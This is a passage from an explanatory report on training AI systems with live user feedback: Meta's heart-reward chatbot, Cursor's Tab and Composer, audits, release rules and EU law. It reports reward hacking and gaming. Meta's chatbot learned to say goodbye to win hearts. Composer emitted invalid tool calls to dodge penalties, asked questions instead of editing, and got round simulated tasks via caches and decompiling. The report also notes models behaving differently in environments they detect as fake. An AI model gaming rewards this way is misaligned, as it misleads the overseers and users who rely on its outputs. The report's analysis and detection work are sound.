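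This is weak support for training on hearts, because people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the largest increase Meta later achieved, 0.028 percentage points, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They raised the share of these replies with hearts to 10%, so the model's predictions are far too high for live traffic. Under the odds rule for rare labels, a predicted 50% chance of a heart corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%.

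They tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). However, it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should refuse.

Most of the support desk's records, like Meta's, contain a judgement of a single reply rather than a comparison of two. In a side experiment on a public dataset, Han and colleagues found that training on single labelled replies instead of pairs lowered accuracy at picking the better of two replies by only about 3%.

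Meta also used the reward model to predict how a new version of the chatbot would perform. It scored ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared their average scores with the change in hearts during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.8 and 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful.

None of those ten versions had been trained directly to get more hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a model is optimised against it. Han and colleagues also advise against using the score alone to approve a release, because it mainly measures positive tone.

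### What happened in the live test

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For each prompt, each version wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored best.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
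| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three versions each answered at least a million live prompts and received roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

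The farewells came from people's habit of ending pleasant conversations with a heart. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily optimised version kept saying goodbye.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. But even at the lower weight, "bye" was almost three times as common as before, safety violations had risen just as much, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

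They suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. Similarly, the desk could give a draft credit for approval only if the refund date matches the bank's table.

### Autocomplete and fresh data

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. To avoid annoying developers with bad suggestions, Jackson and colleagues built caution into the model's reward instead of adding the usual filter. GitHub Copilot reportedly had such a filter in 2022, which hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Tab's reward, in simplified form, is 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other parts of the code.

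They used a policy gradient method, which changes the weights in the direction of

average of [reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | situation)].

Here π is the model's probability of making the suggestion, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest.

The formula is correct only if the suggestions come from the model being trained. After a single update, the existing records all describe the previous version. Cursor therefore releases each new version and collects fresh responses before taking the next training step. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

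Suppose an update to the support desk's drafting model raises the share of refund replies that say "within a few weeks" from 1% to 30%. The old records contain very few reviews of that wording. The desk could give each of those reviews a weight of 30, but such large weights are as risky here as they are when correcting for selective review. A day of new reviews would be a better guide.

Fresh data help only to the extent that the feedback signal reflects quality. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports a higher accept rate, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of JetBrains' coding tools, notes that developers often accept suggestions and leave checking them for later.

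### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. Cursor first trains it on simulated tasks that resemble real sessions as closely as possible, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). But a developer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behaves differently there.

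Cursor therefore continues the training on live use. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from developers' sessions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues explain that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

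In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, developers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no starting rates or margins of error. The measures are also close to the behaviour that Cursor rewards, so they are better evidence that the loop increases that behaviour than that it improves the code. Faster responses could also explain some of the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups.

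A support desk that produces 10,000 drafts a week can't copy this schedule. In five hours it produces about 300 drafts, and reviewers correct about 48 of them. A correction rate based on 300 drafts has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the desk would often miss a real decline of two points. With a week's drafts, the standard error is 0.4 points. The desk probably couldn't justify updating more than once a week, and monthly updates would leave more time for checking.

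### Two exploits and the rules behind them

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Both came from responses that the reward rules left out. Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward, but Tab's simplified numbers show how such rules go wrong. If an edit has a chance p of acceptance, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

On a hard task with a 10% chance, an attempt earns −0.15 on average.

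The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. This has the same effect on a policy gradient as giving the example a reward of zero, which is better than −0.15. By making failed attempts less likely, training made everything else more likely, including invalid calls. Composer began to produce them on tasks where it would probably fail.

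Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. If a broken call scores −0.25, even a poor attempt that scores −0.15 is the better choice.

Composer's other exploit was to ask the developer a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from continuing to ask, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. Cursor has not published the new rule.

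One possible fix is to penalise questions. With a penalty of 0.1, a model would ask only when an edit had less than a 15% chance of acceptance. However, the penalty would also discourage good questions. It may be better to wait for the developer's answer and give the question some of the reward for the edit that follows. Cursor also tests Composer for both faults. One test uses ambiguous requests, and another uses questions that Composer should answer without changing the code.

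The desk could create the same incentives by accident. If its software deletes drafts that fail to load in the reply box, failing to load becomes a way to avoid rejection. If "we are looking into this" never counts as wrong, a model can learn to send it to everyone with a difficult refund. The desk should therefore record a result for every request, even if it is "no usable draft". It should also track how many records it discards for each version, and the share of drafts that answer the customer's question.

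### Can users expose an exploit?

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are easier to catch in live use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a real developer still needs working code, so each exploit, in their words, "essentially becomes a bug report".

Live use can reveal that a reward model has stopped predicting what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version's replies higher more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell in the live test. A second reward model, trained on internal traffic, gave very different ratings. The developers took this as a warning that they had overfitted to the user data.

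But Meta's farewells produced no such warning, because the live measure was heart reactions, which went up. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Even at Cursor, where developers who wanted code and got a question could see that something was wrong, the fall in edits was found through monitoring.

Simulated training also reveals more than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing piece. Automated monitoring tools found both workarounds, though a customer who wanted the feature back might have been happy with the result.

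The argument is weakest when users can't see the fault, because they won't report it. In controlled experiments, people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, and maintainers merged code changes that didn't improve speed.

Live tests and prepared tests therefore catch different faults. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that live tests reveal output that satisfies an automatic grader but feels worse to developers. Prepared tasks with known solutions can reveal output that people like but that doesn't work. Cursor draws its tasks from its own engineers' sessions and replaces them every few months. In live tests, it looks for several measures to move together. This check would have helped at Meta, where hearts rose as follow-up questions fell.

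### Loops published later in 2026

Cursor has since applied the method to choosing between models. Its Router sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model, and Cursor trained it on more than 600,000 live requests. The reward comes from what the developer does next. O'Keefe and Volkov, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, count moving on to another task as a strong sign of success and correcting the agent as a strong sign of failure. By this measure, 96% of the requests that their predictor rated most likely to succeed did so, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely.

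The predictor clearly works, but the measure overstates satisfaction. A developer who gives up and starts something else seems to count as satisfied, and so does one who hasn't found the bug yet. Cursor also measures how much of the agent's code remains in the codebase over time, which should catch some of these cases.

Researchers disagree about how much of the feedback loop to automate. *Position* (2026) argues that waiting for people to decide when and how to update a system wastes the feedback it already receives. *CLaaS* (2026) describes software that stores live conversations, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights into the running model.

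Two customer service systems are updated more cautiously. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), live conversations go into review queues and a set of past cases, but never change the rules or prompts directly. The developers rerun the past cases before accepting any update. *CARE* (2026) inspects live conversations around the clock, but a new version must at least match the current one in offline tests before customers use it, and a person approves each release.

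*CARE* gives good reason for this caution, because no program can certify that a whole service conversation was correct, and a failure may come from the model, a tool, the simulated customer or the judge. If a tool supplied the wrong refund time, for example, retraining the model wouldn't fix it. The desk has the same problems, so it should let the loop collect evidence and propose changes automatically, but have a person decide whether to make them.

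### When the result arrives late

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and developers check in every few hours. Developers will respond less often, but each time they will be judging a finished piece of work.

A late reward also makes it harder to tell which step went wrong. If Composer makes hundreds of tool calls and one names a tool that doesn't exist, the final reward hardly changes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

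The desk's reviewers already write such hints. A hint such as "Check her bank in the refund table" could go just before the date, and the model could learn to check without the reminder. "Her bank takes ten days" would be a poor hint because the weights would then store a fact that may change.

The delay is much longer for refunds than at Cursor. If a model changed every five hours, a ten-day wait would span 48 versions, and most of them would be out of use before their first results arrived. The delay matters less for written corrections, because a corrected refund date remains useful whichever model wrote the draft. The agent that Tablan and colleagues tested stored its lessons as text, although it too learned only after each case had ended.

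Delay can also make every new version look like an improvement. Suppose 5% of replies eventually lead to a complaint, but only a fifth of those complaints arrive within two days. A version released two days ago will show a complaint rate of about 1%, and last month's version will show 5%, even if they are equally good. The desk should wait the same length of time, say 14 days, before labelling replies from any version. In the meantime, it can train on reviewers' edits, then use the late results to check whether those edits were improving the model's replies.

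### Training for one organisation

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often differs from what the general model has seen. Live training suits this because a model that learns only from one company's developers will adapt to their habits without anyone having to describe them.

The specialised model will also adapt to its users' mistakes. In a large pool of users, people who know better may correct an error that others accept, but everyone in a single team may share it. A few active people can also have a large influence in a small group, as with the Adobe user who supplied about 30% of the feedback. The desk should keep running the general model on a random share of cases, so that experts can check whether the specialised one is more accurate or just more familiar.

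The other concern is where the records go. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry that began before the purchase closed. A company that lets a supplier train on its review records should have a contract stating which models may learn from them, who may see them, and what happens to the records and trained weights if the supplier is sold.

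## Auditing quality and deciding on release

Each time the support desk retrains its model or changes its prompt, someone has to decide whether to let the new version answer every customer. The approval rate can't settle this, because it rises both when drafts improve and when their mistakes become more convincing. The desk needs a measure of true quality that wasn't used to build the new version. If it has already trained on expert judgements, it needs fresh ones for the decision.

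### Four checks from outside the loop

| Check | Cost at the desk | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | Ten minutes a draft, or 17 hours per 100 | Rare faults, and facts that the auditor also has wrong |
| Second expert on one audit in five | Another 3 hours per 100 audits | Mistakes that both experts make |
| Planted errors | A few minutes to write each one, plus a review of the real draft afterwards | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
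| Later outcomes | Little staff time, but days or weeks of waiting | Customers who give up, and replies with no measurable result |

For an audit, an expert judges the original draft with the refund table and the customer's history open. The expert doesn't see which version wrote the draft or what the first reviewer decided or edited, since any of these could sway the judgement.

Auditing approved drafts shows how many flawed replies customers receive. To measure how often reviewers catch flaws, the desk also has to audit the drafts they edited or rejected. In a random sample of 400 drafts from the old version, about 80 would be flawed, and reviewers would have approved about 32 of those. The desk would then estimate that reviewers approve 40% of flawed drafts, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

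Small samples can miss rare faults completely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. At a rate of 1.47%, an audit of 100 summaries would have a 23% chance of finding no invented material. It also helps to record how serious each fault is and how long it took to detect, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies' research.

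### Planting errors

The desk can test its reviewers directly by planting errors, because it already knows which of those drafts are flawed. It could put 50 bad drafts into the queue each month, use software to stop them from reaching customers, and count how many drafts the reviewers approve. If they approve 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar test for AI companies, which would measure the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss. Outside testers have tried this on the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

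Planted errors are hard to make realistic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The models easily found the first set of errors, which were very basic, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting important text. The best system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

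The desk can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes from past audits with new customer details. These errors should include omissions, such as a reply that leaves out a fee. Staff should know that some drafts are tests, and the desk has to remove these drafts from its training data.

### Waiting for outcomes

Reopened tickets, corrected refunds and reverted code can reveal mistakes that every reviewer missed, but they are harder to interpret than they look. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) compared two automatic readings of 70,450 support conversations, one of the customer's tone and the other of whether the customer was satisfied and what had gone wrong. The two readings differed 44% of the time. The most common situation was a satisfied customer who had still reported a problem the company could fix, so something may have gone wrong even when the customer's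 last message is friendly.

Code has a similar problem. Studies disagree about whether developers change AI-written code sooner than human-written code, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on the method. The study followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than human-written code. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three comparisons showed this, no more than chance would produce.

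The desk could make the same mistake. If one bank's computers fail and 200 customers write again, that is closer to one event than 200 bad replies. The desk should therefore calculate its margins of error by bank or incident. It also needs to check why a case reopened, since the cause may not be a bad reply, just as developers may change code to add a feature rather than fix a fault. Keyword rules are a poor way to do this. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the rules agreed with human labels much less (a kappa of 0.38) than language models did (0.69 to 0.72).

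### How many audits a decision needs

In the earlier example, 9.5% of the old version's approved drafts were flawed, compared with 15.6% for the version with more convincing mistakes. If the desk audits n approved drafts from each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.095 × 0.905 / n + 0.156 × 0.844 / n).

The table assumes that the audits happen to find exactly these rates.

| Audits of each version | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
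|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 points | 4.7 points | 1.3 | −3.0 to 15.2 |
| 400 | 6.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.6 | 1.5 to 10.7 |

With 100 audits of each version, the data are compatible with the new version being anything from slightly better to much worse. Real samples will also vary, so if the desk required a gap of two standard errors, it would have about a 26% chance of detecting the difference with 100 audits of each and about a 74% chance with 400. The smaller test takes about 33 hours of expert time and the larger one about 133.

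Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that a new version is safe. Suppose the desk wants to rule out an increase of three percentage points or more in the flawed share. If the two versions are equally good, the desk needs about 1,500 audits of each for an 80% chance of doing so. If the new version has cut the flawed share to 4%, as in the example where more drafts were sound, about 135 of each are enough. Large improvements need far fewer audits than small changes, which is a good reason for the desk to release less often and combine several changes in each release.

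### Combining a judge with a few audits

An LLM judge can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but its average is biased in the same way as the approval rate. Prediction-powered inference uses the audits to measure this bias and remove it:

estimate = judge's average on many replies + average of (expert − judge) on the audited replies.

Suppose the judge grades 5,000 approved replies from each version, and both the judge and an expert grade another 400.

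| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: flawed among the 5,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Judge: flawed among the 400 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Expert: flawed among the 400 | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| Expert minus judge | 2.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Corrected estimate | 9.5% | 15.0% |

The new version would have looked better on the judge's scores alone. If the judge missed 40 of the new version's 62 audited flaws and raised four false alarms, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the audits alone. Using the judge with 400 audits is therefore about as precise as using 490 audits without it, and a more accurate judge would save more audits.

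Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement called PPI++:

estimate = expert's average + λ × (judge's average on the 5,000 − judge's average on the 400).

With λ at 1, this is the same formula as before. A lower λ gives the judge less weight. If the judge is useless, the best λ is near zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the audits. In the example, the best λ is about 0.7 and the estimate is 15.2%.

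Each version needs its own audits. If the desk saved money by applying the old version's correction of 2.5 points to the new one, it would estimate 8.5% and release the worse version. Fiedler found a reversal like this with real models and a related correction. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 at telling one model's right answers to biology questions from its wrong ones, but only 0.09 for the other model. Using one correction for both models on these questions favoured the worse model with high confidence.

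How much a judge helps also depends on what it grades. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automatic grades of a support agent matched human grades 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's choices in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. The desk will therefore save more audits on questions of policy than on questions of tone. The method always corrects the judge towards the experts, so it keeps any mistakes the experts make.

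### AdLlama and the limits of rewarding outcomes

A company could train on results instead of reviewers' opinions. Meta did this for a tool that suggests new wordings for Facebook advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same image, title and target audience. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click rate as the better one. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, with penalties for drift and length.

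In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated selected ads. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Since Facebook favours the variations that perform best, some of the gain in clicks could come from the larger number of variations.

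This is good evidence that training on clicks can increase clicks in live use. But the comparison was with imitation, so it doesn't show that clicks are a better reward than advertisers' approvals.

Clicks are also a proxy. Jiang and colleagues explain that the real goal is usually a purchase or another conversion, but that conversions are too rare to give a steady signal. Suppose 5% of people who click go on to buy. At a click rate of 3.1%, 100,000 views bring 155 sales. If more enticing text raises the click rate to 3.3% but attracts less interested people, of whom 4.5% buy, sales fall to about 149. The study does not report conversions, so its results don't rule this out.

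Jiang and colleagues suggest using the same method for customer support, with resolution rates or satisfaction scores as the reward. A model rewarded for fewer reopened tickets could learn to discourage customers from writing back instead of solving their problems. If the desk trains a model on one outcome, it needs to check the result with a different measure.

### A release rule

The rule below puts the burden of proof on the new version. Cursor releases an update if its tests show nothing significantly worse. With only 100 audits of each version, that standard would release the worse version in the example about three times in four.

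1. Before the trial, write down the number of audits, the largest acceptable rise in flawed replies (here three points) and which faults count as serious, such as promising money that the customer isn't owed.
2. Rerun past cases and have someone read any new prompt.
3. Give the new version a random tenth of live cases, with the same reviewers as the old one. At 10,000 drafts a week, this yields about 900 approved drafts in the first week, enough for 400 audits.
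4. Release the version only if the whole 95% interval for the rise is below three points, the audits reveal no new kind of serious fault and no important topic has clearly got worse.
5. Use approval, edits and speed only to choose between versions that pass.
6. If the result is unclear, keep the old version or carry out a second batch of audits of a size fixed in advance. Checking after every few audits and stopping when the result looks good makes a bad release more likely.

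In the example, approval rose from 84% to 90%, but the desk keeps the old version because the interval with 400 audits runs from 1.5 to 10.7 points.

Audits alone can't rule out rare, serious faults. If 400 audits find none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 68 of the 9,000 replies that staff would approve each week. The desk should use a program to check every reply for the faults it can recognise, such as a date that contradicts the refund table.

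### Watching for trouble after release

The desk should keep auditing about 100 approved replies a week. One week's figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a four-week average, with a standard error of 1.5 points, is a better guide. The desk should also keep the old version running on a few per cent of cases. If approval rises for both versions, the reviewers or the cases have changed rather than the model.

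| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rises but audited quality does not | Drafts need fewer changes of tone | Mistakes have become more convincing | Read the flawed drafts that reviewers approved |
| Fewer edits | Drafts are better | Staff have stopped fixing small faults | Audit drafts that staff sent unchanged |
| Less time per review | Drafts are shorter or clearer | Staff trust the model too much or are rushing | Compare the results of planted errors with earlier months |

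Before any release, the desk should save the old model, prompt, rules and settings as one package and practise switching back to it. One named person should be able to switch back without calling a meeting, as soon as a threshold agreed in advance is crossed. Keeping refund times in the help documents, outside the package, means that switching back won't restore outdated ones.

Switching back does not undo the harm. If the worse version had answered every customer for two weeks, staff would have approved 18,000 of its drafts, including about 2,800 flawed ones. The desk would need to find and correct the false promises among them. It should also stop training on those 18,000 records until experts have checked them.

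### What the EU AI Act requires

Two of the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems concern human review and learning from it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

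Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to make people catch mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between a system's provider and the company that uses it. The company using the system sets the quotas and deadlines that shape how carefully people check. Planting errors for reviewers to find would give both companies evidence of whether the oversight works.

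Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after they go into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address such feedback loops. A model that trains on its own approved drafts is an obvious example. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that a company retrains and tests offline before each release, but the same precautions make sense.

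Neither article applies yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that retrains often should take advice on whether an update counts as such a change. Most of the technical standards are still unfinished, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

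A desk that only answers questions about refunds probably isn't high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the stand-alone high-risk category covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An AI system that used the desk's review records to appraise staff could therefore count as high-risk, even if the drafting model did not.

### Reusing customers' and workers' data

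The AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in force. Under the GDPR, a company that collects a customer's message to answer it can't assume that it may also train a model on the message. It needs a legal basis for the training and has to tell people about it. The same applies to records of how individual staff review drafts. Consent is a weak basis for staff data, because employees may feel unable to refuse.

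The EU may loosen its rules on training AI with personal data. On 21 October 2026 its member states agreed on a position that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many companies already rely on this basis, but that its use for training is disputed. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI*, its statement on the member states' vote, that the change would create "massive loopholes". The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

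Replacing names with codes doesn't take the records outside the GDPR if the desk can still link "staff code 22" to a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' position would keep the existing definition of personal data. The desk should therefore remove reviewers' codes from the drafting model's training data and limit who can see them elsewhere. It should also record which customers' messages went into each version, so that it can leave a customer's data out of the next version if they object.
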